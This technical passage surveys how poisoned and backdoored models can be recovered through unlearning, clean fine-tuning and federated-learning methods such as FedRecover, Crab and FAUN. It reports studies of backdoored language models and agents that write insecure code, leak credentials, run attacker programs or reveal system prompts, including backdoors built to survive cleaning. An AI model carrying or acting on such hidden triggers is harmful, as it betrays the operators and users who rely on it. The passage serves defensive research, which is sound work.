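Researchers usually evaluate unlearning with membership inference, which predicts whether an example was in the training data. The simplest version classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is unusually low. Most of the eight methods did well on this test, partly because the test is weak. When Pawelczyk and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of unseen examples, it detected few of the training examples even before unlearning, so a method could pass without removing anything.

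The test also can't establish that a backdoor is gone, because it measures whether a model remembers particular examples, and a backdoor is a general rule learned from them. A model could have an ordinary loss on all 355 altered Disney reviews and still respond to the word in a new review. *Position* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models and recommends testing with poison because this checks whether the behaviour has gone.

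The Gaussian attack is a more sensitive test of whether a model retains information about the poisoned examples. The tester keeps a record of the noise added to each image and checks whether the trained model's gradients align with it. In one example, the average alignment was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after the operator continued training with added noise. Perfect unlearning would reduce it to zero, so about two-thirds of the alignment remained. This is a serious privacy failure, but it is weaker evidence that the model is still unsafe, because the noise barely affects the model's accuracy.

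Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison is so hard to remove. The first is that poisoned examples move the model further than the same number of random clean examples, so undoing them takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poisoned examples move the model in a direction almost at right angles to the gradients from clean data, so more training on clean data would not help much. They found support for both in experiments with linear models on fixed image features, which are much simpler than the networks the explanations are about.

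A model that is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one can still behave differently on some inputs. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports such differences on slightly altered versions of the removed examples, using only clean data. The formal guarantee allows this because it applies to the probabilities of outcomes over many runs and doesn't require any two particular models to agree.

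### Working from part of the poison

An operator will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues call repairing a model from a partial list "corrective unlearning". They judge a method by its accuracy on the inputs that the attack affects and on all other inputs, as the share of poisoned examples identified varies. Retraining on the remaining data had no effect on the backdoor they tested until that share reached 80%, and methods that fine-tune on the remaining data have the same weakness.

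In one set of tests, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. For each weight, SSD compares its importance to the identified poison with its importance to the whole training set. If the ratio is above a threshold, SSD divides the weight by an amount proportional to the ratio. At a typical setting of the method's scaling constant, a weight 800 times as important to the poison as to the whole training set would shrink to 1/800 of its value. SSD doesn't train on the remaining data, so the model doesn't relearn the poison that the operator missed.

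However, the method lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100. It also failed completely when the attacker had swapped the labels of two classes. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights in the backdoored model had extremely high ratios, some around 800, while the highest ratio after the label swap was below 200. The method could shrink the few weights where the backdoor was concentrated, but the confusion between classes was spread across many weights.

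SSD also did badly in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, even when all the poison had been identified. They think this is because their attacks were more adversarial. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a method that works against Goel and colleagues' white pixels will also work against subtler poison.

The settings are also hard to choose, because the operator doesn't know the trigger and can't measure whether it still works. Goel and colleagues chose settings using the average of the model's accuracy on ordinary validation data and the share of identified poison on which its answer had changed. Potion, which the previous section compared with retraining, shrinks more and more weights until the model gives the attacker's labels to less than a chosen share of the identified poison.

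REM, the 2025 method by Schoepf and colleagues, is designed for both concentrated and scattered corruption:

1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the network.
2. Remove as much of the corruption as possible from the original part, without using the remaining training data.
3. Train on the remaining data to restore accuracy, steering any corruption still in it towards the new neurons.
4. Discard or switch off the new neurons.

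Without the third step, the original network would relearn the backdoor from the poisoned examples that were missed. In the comparison described earlier, REM was the only method tested that did well on random label errors, swapped classes and backdoors, with anywhere from 10% to 100% of the corrupted examples identified. The tests used only image classifiers, and the backdoor was again a fixed trigger, so they don't show whether REM would work against the attacks that defeated SSD.

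Mozafari and colleagues offer a correction for operators who no longer have the training data. It uses task arithmetic, which treats a change in a model's weights as something that can be added or subtracted. The operator imitates the suspected corruption to estimate how it changed the weights, then subtracts the estimated change. In tests, this almost eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, and restored much of the accuracy lost to label errors. The operator has to guess the type of corruption correctly, which is difficult for a backdoor whose trigger nobody has seen.

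Removing only part of an attacker's data can also harm the model. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who submits poison along with examples that cancel its effect, so the model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the cancelling examples, and the poison takes effect. A cleaning tool could do the same by accident if it flagged only those examples. Certified removal would not prevent this, because a model retrained without the cancelling examples would be poisoned too.

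## Cleaning the model by regular fine-tuning

Unlike unlearning, fine-tuning on clean data doesn't require a list of poisoned examples, so operators can use it even if they haven't noticed an attack. Many operators already fine-tune their models at every update, so if ordinary updates removed the poison, scheduled recovery would require almost no extra work.

### The theorem for convex models

Li and colleagues prove that fine-tuning removes poison from models with strongly convex losses. A loss is strongly convex with constant σ if its slope changes by at least σ for every unit the parameters move, and smooth with constant γ if the slope changes by at most γ per unit. The poisoned model minimises a mixture of two losses:

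L_mix = α · Lₚ + (1 − α) · L_b

Here α is the poisoned share of the data, Lₚ is the attacker's loss (low when the trigger works), and L_b is the ordinary loss on clean data.

The bound in the first section on the distance between the poisoned and clean models follows from comparing slopes. At the clean model, L_b has zero slope, so the slope of the mixture is α·G, where G is the slope of Lₚ there. The slope of the mixture is zero at the poisoned model and changes by at least α·σₚ + (1 − α)·σ_b per unit of distance, so the two models are at most α·G / (α·σₚ + (1 − α)·σ_b) apart.

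The operator then fine-tunes on clean data by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is 1/(σ_b·t) at step t. According to the theorem, the model comes within a distance ε of the clean one after about

α · γₚ / (ε · (α · σₚ + (1 − α) · σ_b))

steps, where γₚ is the smoothness constant of the attacker's loss.

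Suppose 10% of the data is poisoned, G and γₚ are both 20, and σₚ and σ_b are both 1. The poisoned model starts at most 2 units from the clean one and comes within 0.01 units of it after 200 steps. With 32 headlines per step, that is a little over two passes through one month of the news site's data. If 20% of the data is poisoned, getting that close takes 400 steps.

The real number is probably much higher. The proof assumes that the poisoned model starts more than (γ_b/σ_b)² from the clean one, where γ_b is the smoothness constant of the ordinary loss. This assumption is missing from the theorem. If the model starts closer, the bound no longer depends on the poisoned share. The proof also seems to mistakenly apply a standard limit on the squared distance to the best model to the distance itself.

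The site's estimate of average reading time shows why the square matters. With a squared loss, the learning rate 1/(σ_b·t) turns fine-tuning into a running average of the new readings. The first step replaces the poisoned estimate completely with a clean reading. The remaining error comes from natural variation between readers and shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so an estimate ten times as precise needs a hundred times as many readings. With the square restored, the example needs 40,000 steps instead of 200.

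Enough clean fine-tuning still removes the poison, but the theorem is a poor guide to how much is needed. A learning rate that starts high and then falls removes poison fastest. The running average also illustrates this corollary, which proved more useful in practice than the theorem.

### How long backdoors survive in image classifiers

Li and colleagues measured how long backdoors last in deep networks. They define a backdoor's survivability as the number of updates after poisoning stops during which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold, which they set at 50%. A survivability of zero therefore means that one clean update brought the success rate down to 50% or less, but a rate just under 50% could still be high enough for an attacker.

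The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs. Half of each training set was used to train an initial model, a small network called ResNet-9, and the other half was used for 15 updates. Each update made five passes through data that had drifted slightly since the last one, with the digits rotated further or the colours of the photographs shifted. The attacker poisoned 10% of either the initial data or the first update, using one of three attacks. BadNets adds a small patch to the image, Blend overlays a faint pattern, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

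All three backdoors faded over the clean updates. Those planted in the initial training usually lasted longer than those planted in an update, perhaps because training from scratch builds them more deeply into the network. Backdoors with more visible triggers also lasted longer. WaNet, whose trigger is the hardest to see, had the lowest survivability, so an attacker using these methods has to choose between hiding the trigger and making the backdoor last.

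Increasing the training at each update from five passes to 20 quadrupled the work but reduced survivability only slightly. Raising the learning rate had a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 0.5, survivability fell to zero for every attack, but accuracy after 15 updates fell from 99% to 91% on MNIST and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10, a loss too large to accept in practice.

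Varying the learning rate within each update avoided most of the damage. The rate rose steadily from zero to 0.5 and then fell back to zero. In most cases the backdoor dropped below the threshold after one update, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. The large steps seem to disrupt the backdoor, and the small steps at the end let the model recover its performance on the ordinary task.

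### Why a larger dose can be easier to remove

Contrary to the theorem, survivability in the networks rose with the poisoned share only up to a point, then fell to zero for every attack. The rise may simply reflect how well the model learned the backdoor, because in these experiments the backdoor didn't have to work reliably at the start.

The fall is more surprising. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) offer a plausible explanation in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They fine-tuned poisoned CIFAR-10 classifiers on clean data and found that this worked when 10% or 20% of the training data was poisoned, but mostly failed at 5% or less. With 10% poison, images with the trigger formed a separate group in the features the network computes just before its last layer, so a small change to that layer could disconnect the group from the attacker's chosen class. With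 1%, they were mixed in with clean images of that class, and fine-tuning could not easily change one without the other.

The theorem can't capture this. In a linear classifier on fixed features, poison changes only the weights, so more poison just moves the model further away.

Pictures of features are fairly weak evidence, so Min and colleagues also tried forcing the features to change. They replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and trained the rest of the network. The table shows attack success rates with 1% poison.

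| Attack | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random last layer, rest retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 100% | 99.83% | 3.18% |
| Blended | 98.12% | 82.36% | 8.50% |
| SSBA (a different faint trigger in each image) | 79.54% | 30.16% | 5.58% |
| Label-consistent (labels left correct) | 99.16% | 94.83% | 64.97% |

Forcing the features to change worked much better, which supports the explanation, but it lowered clean accuracy by about three points. The final method, feature shift tuning, trains the whole network and adds a penalty that pushes the last layer away from its old weights. It took only ten passes and still performed well with as few as 50 clean images.

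Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found a similar pattern in *TARE*, where they fine-tuned models with a BadNets backdoor in two setups. In the setup with 10% poisoned data, fine-tuning brought the attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 models. With 5% poisoned data, it did so in one of eight. The setups also used different networks, so the poisoned share may not be the only cause of the difference.

Li and colleagues' main results look optimistic because their attacker poisoned 10% of the data, while the news site's 1.8% is well within the range where ordinary fine-tuning failed on images.

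### Learning-rate schedules as a cleaning method

Researchers had already noticed the effect of the learning rate in BERT, a language model that developers commonly fine-tune for tasks such as classifying text. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) reports that backdoors worked much less often after fine-tuning at higher rates, but that high rates could also harm ordinary performance. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), two existing backdoors began to weaken at a learning rate of 0.00005, the top of the usual range for BERT, and worked less than half the time at 0.00007. The paper's own backdoor kept working until the rate was too high for training to succeed.

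*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced a cleaning method called super-fine-tuning. The learning rate cycles repeatedly between a low base and a high peak, and the peak becomes much lower after about ten passes through the data. On a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor, 100 passes of conventional fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 97.8%. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 8.2% in about five minutes on one GPU, with 93.7% clean accuracy. It also used the least compute of the defences compared in the paper. Against a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-100, it took 0.147 GPU-hours, while Neural Cleanse, which first tries to reconstruct the trigger, took 0.997.

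But Sha and colleagues assumed that the defender has a clean copy of the training data. A fifth of it was enough in most cases. With a tenth, the Blended attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 fixed that but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. If the same proportion held for text, the news site would need about 32,000 verified headlines from its five-year archive of 162,000. All the attacks poisoned 10% of the data, so these tests don't show whether super-fine-tuning works when less of the data is poisoned.

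Accuracy figures in such comparisons also need care, because a gain after cleaning may come just from finishing the model's original training. Xu and colleagues ran the same defences on models trained in the same way but with almost no poison, usually ten images. For models whose original training had ended with a falling learning rate, three defences that rely on fine-tuning lowered accuracy by an average of 0.50 points in one set of tests and 0.78 in another. For models whose rate had stayed high throughout, the same three defences raised accuracy by about two points.

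### If the poison keeps arriving

Li and colleagues mostly studied an attacker who poisons once. When they let the attacker poison two or five updates before stopping, the backdoor generally lasted longer, though not for every attack and dataset. Survivability remained zero with the rising and falling learning rate.

Survivability counts only the updates after the attack ends, so this doesn't help an operator whose attacker never stops. A cleaned model may also be easier to poison than one that was never poisoned. Sha and colleagues removed a BadNets backdoor from a CIFAR-10 model and then trained it on data with 10% poison. The attack success rate returned to 93.5% within two passes over the data, while a never-poisoned model took seven to reach a similar level. The same happened with the other defences they tried.

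Far fewer poisoned images can also bring a backdoor back. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the group behind feature shift tuning took cleaned models, including some cleaned by its own method, and trained each for five passes on 1,000 mostly clean images. These included less than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack, or fewer than 25 if the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10. In models cleaned by feature shift tuning, the attack success rate recovered to about 85% on average. Models that had never contained the backdoor hardly learned it from the same images.

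Cleaning had therefore hidden the backdoor without removing everything the model had learned about it. Fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contained the real trigger gave lasting protection, but a defender rarely knows the trigger. The 2024 paper instead proposes reconstructing likely triggers and using them to push the model further from its poisoned state. In tests, this kept the attack success rate low after the same retraining.

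On the news site, 50 bad headlines a month could easily be enough to restore a backdoor that the last cleaning had suppressed. The error of the weighted average in the first section depends only on the parameter's current value, so past poisoning has no further effect once the parameter is corrected. That example therefore probably understates how quickly a backdoor can return in a deep network.

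### Backdoors in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made the durability of backdoors in language models widely known. One of its main results, as summarised in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), was that models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code kept it through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more insecure code after this training, though this may have been chance. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. However, Hubinger and colleagues did not plant the backdoors during pretraining, so their results don't show what happens to poison from a web crawl.

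Clean pretraining weakens some backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch languages. It worked almost every time just after the poisoning, then slowly became less reliable over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. The rate of decline depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, but the researchers tested only three mixtures, too few to explain why.

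*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracked backdoors through two rounds of fine-tuning. The backdoors made the model refuse to answer when asked whether a film review was positive. The first round used clean examples of the same task, which should be close to ideal for cleaning. The second taught the model programming and mathematics, with some clean film reviews mixed in. The table gives the attack success rate at release and after each round.

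| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary data poisoning | 46%, then 0%, then 0% | 87%, then 4%, then 2% |
| Written directly into the weights | 53%, then 54%, then 52% | 49%, then 53%, then 55% |
| Designed to survive fine-tuning | 100%, then 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100%, then 100% |

Fine-tuning worked well against ordinary poisoning in these two models, although the backdoor in the Qwen model had worked less than half the time before fine-tuning. It had no measurable effect on the other two types in either model. In a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters, the ordinary backdoor still worked 70% of the time after the first round, while the success rate of the backdoor written into the weights fell from 69% to 48%.

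When the second round included film reviews, the most durable backdoor in the Qwen model worked every time, and accuracy on film reviews was about 88%. Without the reviews, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy fell to about 81%. Freezing part of the model had the same effect on the backdoor as including the reviews. Operators replay old data or freeze weights to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks, but these measures can also stop it from forgetting the backdoor, even if every replayed example is clean.

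Fine-tuning on an unrelated task is also unreliable. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's first message. After the model was fine-tuned on news classification, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Checking the model's accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor, because it classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

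### Agents that go through further training

Companies often turn a language model into an agent in two stages. They first train it to imitate records of successful work, then use reinforcement learning on tasks it attempts itself. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in the starting model would survive both stages. The agents repaired software, and the backdoor made them send a file of credentials to the attacker when the code contained a certain comment. Before the further training, the attack succeeded in all 100 test cases.

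| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after imitation | After reinforcement | Backdoor designed to last, after imitation | After reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Imitation training removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this is a difference of only six cases.

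Planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model also reduced the share of software problems it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the further training did not repair this. A customer would probably have rejected such a model, so its results are weaker evidence than those of the 7-billion-parameter model, which improved at its task while keeping the backdoor.

More imitation training helped mainly when the data was new. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on new records lowered the rate to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at repairs, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. Zhan and colleagues also did not establish whether the agent remained as useful. Still, the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that image models forget backdoors faster when the data changes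 more, and it is mildly encouraging for operators who fine-tune on fresh data every month.

Poison from pretraining looks harder to remove. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer, through imitation learning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a word that can occur naturally in file paths, and the other was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it.

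With the file-path trigger, the attack worked on 92.0% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model after imitation, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement. By the end of training, the success rate was 51.9% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The rare-string trigger worked much less well, reaching 10.5% in the largest model. Imitation raised the success rate because a freshly pretrained model can't yet act as an agent.

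These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who gave each agent one try per case. Hu and colleagues counted a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. A rate of 92.7% over 32 tries implies an average of at least 8% per try, though it could be much higher. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the second better reflects the situation of an attacker whose trigger turns up every day. An agent that obeys the trigger only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent encounters.

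### When fine-tuning counts as recovery

An operator can rely on a proof of recovery only when the model is strongly convex (for example, a regularised linear classifier on features from a trusted network), the poisoning has stopped, and the clean data resembles the original data. Retraining such a simple model from scratch usually takes minutes and gives a stronger guarantee, so fine-tuning it for recovery makes little sense.

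For a deep network, fine-tuning can reasonably count as recovery from a particular backdoor if the operator knows the trigger, has stopped the source of the poison and finds that the trigger works no more often than it would on a clean model. A learning rate that rises and falls gives the best chance of reducing the trigger's success rate to that level. For an agent, the test needs thousands of attempts, because a trigger that works 2% of the time can still fail 100 times in a row.

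An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, and detectors often miss a backdoor that fine-tuning has weakened. The news site's monthly update is then a useful precaution, but it doesn't count as a recovery, so the operator shouldn't restart the recovery interval after it or delete an old restore point just because the model has since trained on clean headlines.

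## Recovering a model trained by many clients

Most of the methods so far need the operator to have the training data. In federated learning, the data stays with the clients that train the shared model, such as phones. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client uses its own data to calculate an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard.

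An attacker can join by registering fake clients or taking over real ones, and can then send any update. To plant a backdoor, for example, malicious clients can train on data that contains the trigger and multiply their updates by ten to outweigh the honest ones. Since the server never receives the clients' data, it usually has to remove whole clients instead of individual poisoned examples.

The simplest way to recover is to drop the malicious clients and retrain from scratch with the rest. But a phone that took part in 2,000 rounds would have to compute and upload updates for 2,000 more. Restoring an earlier model could save much of this work, but the server's operator may not know in which round the attack began.

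### Estimating updates instead of asking for them

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) moves most of the work to the server. During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update from each round. Once a detector has identified the malicious clients, the server removes them, returns to the initial model and repeats all the rounds, estimating most of the remaining clients' updates.

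The server can't simply reuse the stored updates, because the clients calculated them for a poisoned model. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the recovered models did little better than random guessing. FedRecover instead adjusts each stored update for the difference between the two models:

estimated update = stored update + H · (recovered model − original model)

Here H is the curvature of the client's loss, averaged along the line between the two models.

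Suppose several news sites jointly estimate how long readers spend on a story, and one site's readers average 60 seconds. With a squared loss, that site's update is the current estimate minus 60, and the server subtracts a fraction of it. Suppose poisoning raised the shared estimate to 66 in some round, so the stored update is 6. If the estimate in the same round of the recovery is 62, the site would send 2. The curvature is 1, so the formula gives the same value, 6 + 1 × (62 − 66) = 2. Reusing the stored 6 would lower the estimate by three times as much as it should.

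For a model with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries. FedRecover avoids building H by using L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the product of H and the difference between the models. It compares a client's exact updates from a few earlier recovery rounds with the stored updates from the same rounds. If the site's exact update was 3, the stored one was 8, and the recovered estimate was 5 seconds lower than the original, the curvature is (3 − 8)/(−5) = 1.

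The server therefore still needs some exact updates, and it asks for them at four points:

- Warm-up: every client sends exact updates in the first 20 rounds.
- Periodic correction: every client sends one in every tenth round after that.
- Abnormality fixing: a client sends one if any entry in its estimated update is above a threshold, because a very large wrong estimate could do a lot of damage.
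- Final tuning: every client sends exact updates in the last five rounds.

These are the default settings. The server sets the threshold so that, in every round of the original training, at most one in a million entries in the remaining clients' updates exceeded it.

### The distance from a retrained model

Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the recovered model, ŵₜ, and a model retrained from scratch without the malicious clients, wₜ. After t rounds,

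‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖ ≤ qᵗ · ‖ŵ₀ − w₀‖ + ηM · (1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q), where q = √(1 − ημ)

In this bound, η is the learning rate, μ is the smallest curvature of the loss, and M is the largest error in any estimated update. The first term comes from the difference between the starting models and shrinks to zero. The second term levels off at ηM/(1 − q), which is about 2M/μ when the learning rate is small. If μ = 1 and M = 0.01, the recovered and retrained models end up at most about 0.02 apart. If the estimates are exact, the recovered model converges to the retrained one.

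The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, the learning rate is small enough, the server uses FedAvg (an average of client updates weighted by how much data each client has), and abnormality fixing is off. It also assumes that the server has found every malicious client. As in the earlier convex proofs, requiring strong convexity excludes neural networks, so Cao and colleagues rely on experiments for those.

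The correction period, the number of rounds between periodic corrections, doesn't appear in the bound. In the proof, an exact round adds no new error but doesn't erase the old error, so correcting every tenth round lowers the long-run limit by only about a tenth. Correction probably helps mainly because fresh updates improve the curvature estimates and keep M small, but M is a given constant in the theorem. Cao and colleagues write that the bound shrinks exponentially as clients do more work. This is true only when M is zero, and "more work" here means more rounds, not more frequent corrections.

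### Choosing the correction period

The cost to clients is easier to calculate. With T rounds in total, T_w of warm-up, T_f of final tuning and a correction period of T_c, each client computes about

T_w + T_f + (T − T_w − T_f)/T_c

exact updates, not counting abnormality fixing. For 2,000 rounds with the default settings, this is 222 updates, a saving of 89% compared with retraining. A correction period of five would save 79%, and a period of 20 would save 94%. In tests on MNIST, the handwritten digits, error stayed almost unchanged up to a period of about ten and rose when the period was much longer. Going beyond ten therefore risks accuracy to save a few more percentage points of work.

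The table shows what happened on MNIST when Cao and colleagues left out parts of the method. They used an attack that lowers overall accuracy.

| Version | Test error | Client work saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 7% | 88% |
| No final tuning | 9% | 88% |
| No abnormality fixing | 26% | 89% |
| No periodic correction | 37% | 93% |
| Exact rounds only, no estimates | 61% | 89% |

The last row shows that the few exact rounds alone leave a poor model, so the estimates contribute materially to the recovery. Without periodic correction, clients should have saved almost 99% of the work but saved only 93%, presumably because poor estimates triggered abnormality fixing more often.

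When 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor, the attack worked every time on the poisoned model. The full FedRecover method and retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%, and FedRecover saved clients 88% of the work on average. On clothing images, shopping records and phone-sensor data, FedRecover also performed about as well as retraining.

Retraining can use fewer rounds if clients do more training in each one. In one test, this used 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on the server needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and did much worse when those examples had a different mix of classes from the clients' data.

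FedRecover needs a lot of storage, up to 200 GB in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that it would need about 100 TB for a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds of training a small image network. The server also takes time to estimate the clients' updates, so saving work for clients doesn't necessarily make recovery faster. In a later simulation in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), FedRecover took 790 seconds and retraining took 406.

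### Storing less and going back less far

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a method that reduces both the storage and the number of rounds to repeat. Crab divides training into windows, each ending when the loss has fallen by 10%. The server keeps the 60% of rounds in each window in which the model changed most, and the 70% of client updates in each of those rounds that are closest in direction to the combined update. It therefore stores 42% of the updates that FedRecover would store.

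Crab also avoids restarting from the initial model. The server adds up the malicious clients' influence on each stored model and chooses the latest one where this total is at most 30% of the honest clients' influence. The honest clients then retrain from that model, running one round for each later stored round. For each update, the server takes the direction from the client's new training and the length from the stored update.

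In tests with 20 clients and 40 rounds, recovery usually began from the fifth to seventh round when 10% of the clients were malicious, and from the second or third when half were. With half the clients malicious, a backdoor attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to 46.69%. Crab raised it to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% for retraining. The attack success rate fell to around 10%, which is about what a clean model would score because a tenth of the test images belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

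Jiang and colleagues call the recovery certified because they bound the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one. This guarantee is much weaker than certified removal from a central model, where the recovered and retrained models are hard to tell apart statistically. In the proof, both models start from the rollback point Crab chose, and the bound adds up how far each could have moved since. If the rollback point already contains a backdoor, the retrained model starts with it too. The bound also grows with the number of rounds, and algebra mistakes in the 2024 proof make the stated bound too small. Its advantage over FedRecover's bound is that it doesn't require a convex loss.

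Rolling back to a slightly poisoned model is a reasonable compromise if the attack only lowers accuracy, since further training can repair that. It is riskier if the attack plants a backdoor, which can survive a lot of clean training.

Other methods store even less. *Defending Federated Learning System from Poisoning Attacks via Efficient Unlearning* (Cai, Gu and Lei, 2025) limits storage, rollback and retraining to a sliding window of recent rounds. The server looks for malicious clients only after accuracy drops significantly. A backdoor may never cause such a drop, so the window may no longer hold a clean model by the time somebody notices the attack. *FedTrident* (2026), a system for classifying road conditions, stores one running total of each client's updates and subtracts the malicious clients' share. This takes very little storage and computation, but it is only approximate because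 the poison also affected the updates that honest clients sent later.

### Recovery without a central server

Stored updates can reveal information about a client's private data. *PDLRecover* adapts FedRecover to decentralised learning, in which clients exchange updates without a server, and is designed to keep those updates secret.

It uses Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number as the value of a random polynomial at zero and gives each participant one other point on the curve. Suppose two clients hide their updates, 5 and 3, in the lines 5 + 2x and 3 + 4x. One participant receives the values at x = 1, which are 7 and 7, and another receives the values at x = 2, which are 9 and 11. Each adds its two values, giving 14 and 20. The line through these points is 8 + 6x, and its value at zero is 8, the sum of the two updates, which neither participant has learned individually.

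Clients store their shares from each round and use them to estimate updates during recovery. They compute exact updates in the first 25 rounds, then every 30 rounds, and in the last 25 rounds. The paper's bound has the same form as FedRecover's and also assumes a strongly convex loss and a complete list of malicious clients.

Secret sharing works for sums, but L-BFGS also divides by quantities that depend on the updates, so estimating curvature separately from each share and combining the results doesn't generally give the same answer as estimating it from the full updates. The proof defines the combined result as the curvature estimate and assumes that its error is bounded, so it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Clients also stop using secret sharing in the final 25 rounds, which leaves a gap in the privacy protection.

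In tests with 200 clients, up to 60 of them malicious, accuracy on the digits and clothing images was about 91% after recovery, compared with about 93% after retraining. Recovery took about a third less time than retraining. That is a modest saving for a method that needs exact updates in only about 80 of 1,000 rounds, and computing the estimates probably takes much of the remaining time. The attack was a backdoor, but the paper reports accuracy and not the attack success rate, so the results don't show whether recovery removed the backdoor.

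### Removing the malicious clients' direction

Zhao and colleagues' method, FAUN, starts from the poisoned model and doesn't replay the training. It assumes that malicious clients keep pushing the model in roughly the same direction, and estimates this direction by averaging each malicious client's last ten updates. The server then searches for a small addition that would make the direction as harmful as possible, measured by the loss on a small clean dataset. Subtracting the average and the addition together is meant to cancel more of the poison than subtracting the average alone.

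The server repeats this in each of the first ten recovery rounds while the honest clients train as usual. The honest clients then train for another 40 rounds to restore accuracy. (As printed, the formula moves the model further in the malicious direction, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.)

FAUN reduced the success rate of backdoors from 99.8% to 0.5% on MNIST, from 88.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.2% to 2.7% on a collection of news articles. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was within half a percentage point of retraining in all three cases. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues also compared it with the earlier methods:

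| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |
| FedRecover | 90.4% | 0.5% | 744 s |
| Crab | 93.7% | 0.8% | 338 s |
| FAUN | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |

The settings were the defaults from the earlier papers and may not have suited this system. FedRecover's defaults, for example, come from training runs of 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, while this system's training run had 200.

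FAUN has no formal guarantee, and the clean dataset may be hard to get when all the real data belongs to clients. The server also has to keep recent updates from every client, since it doesn't know in advance which ones are malicious. An attacker who plants a backdoor and then behaves normally for ten rounds would leave FAUN with little information about the attack. *FedUP* (2025), which removes malicious clients' influence by pruning the model, likewise assumes that detection happens in a round when the attack is active.

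Results vary widely among the other methods that have no proof. *FedCARE* (2026) reports tests in which its own method reduced a backdoor's success rate to 0%, while two others left it above 25%.

The next table compares the four main methods. The accuracy figures are for MNIST after a backdoor attack and come from each method's own paper, so each is comparable only with the retraining figure beside it.

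| Method | What it stores | Rounds of exact client work | Accuracy, recovered and retrained | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedRecover | Every model and client update | About 222, instead of 2,000 | 93% and 93% | Bounded distance from a retrained model, if the loss is strongly convex |
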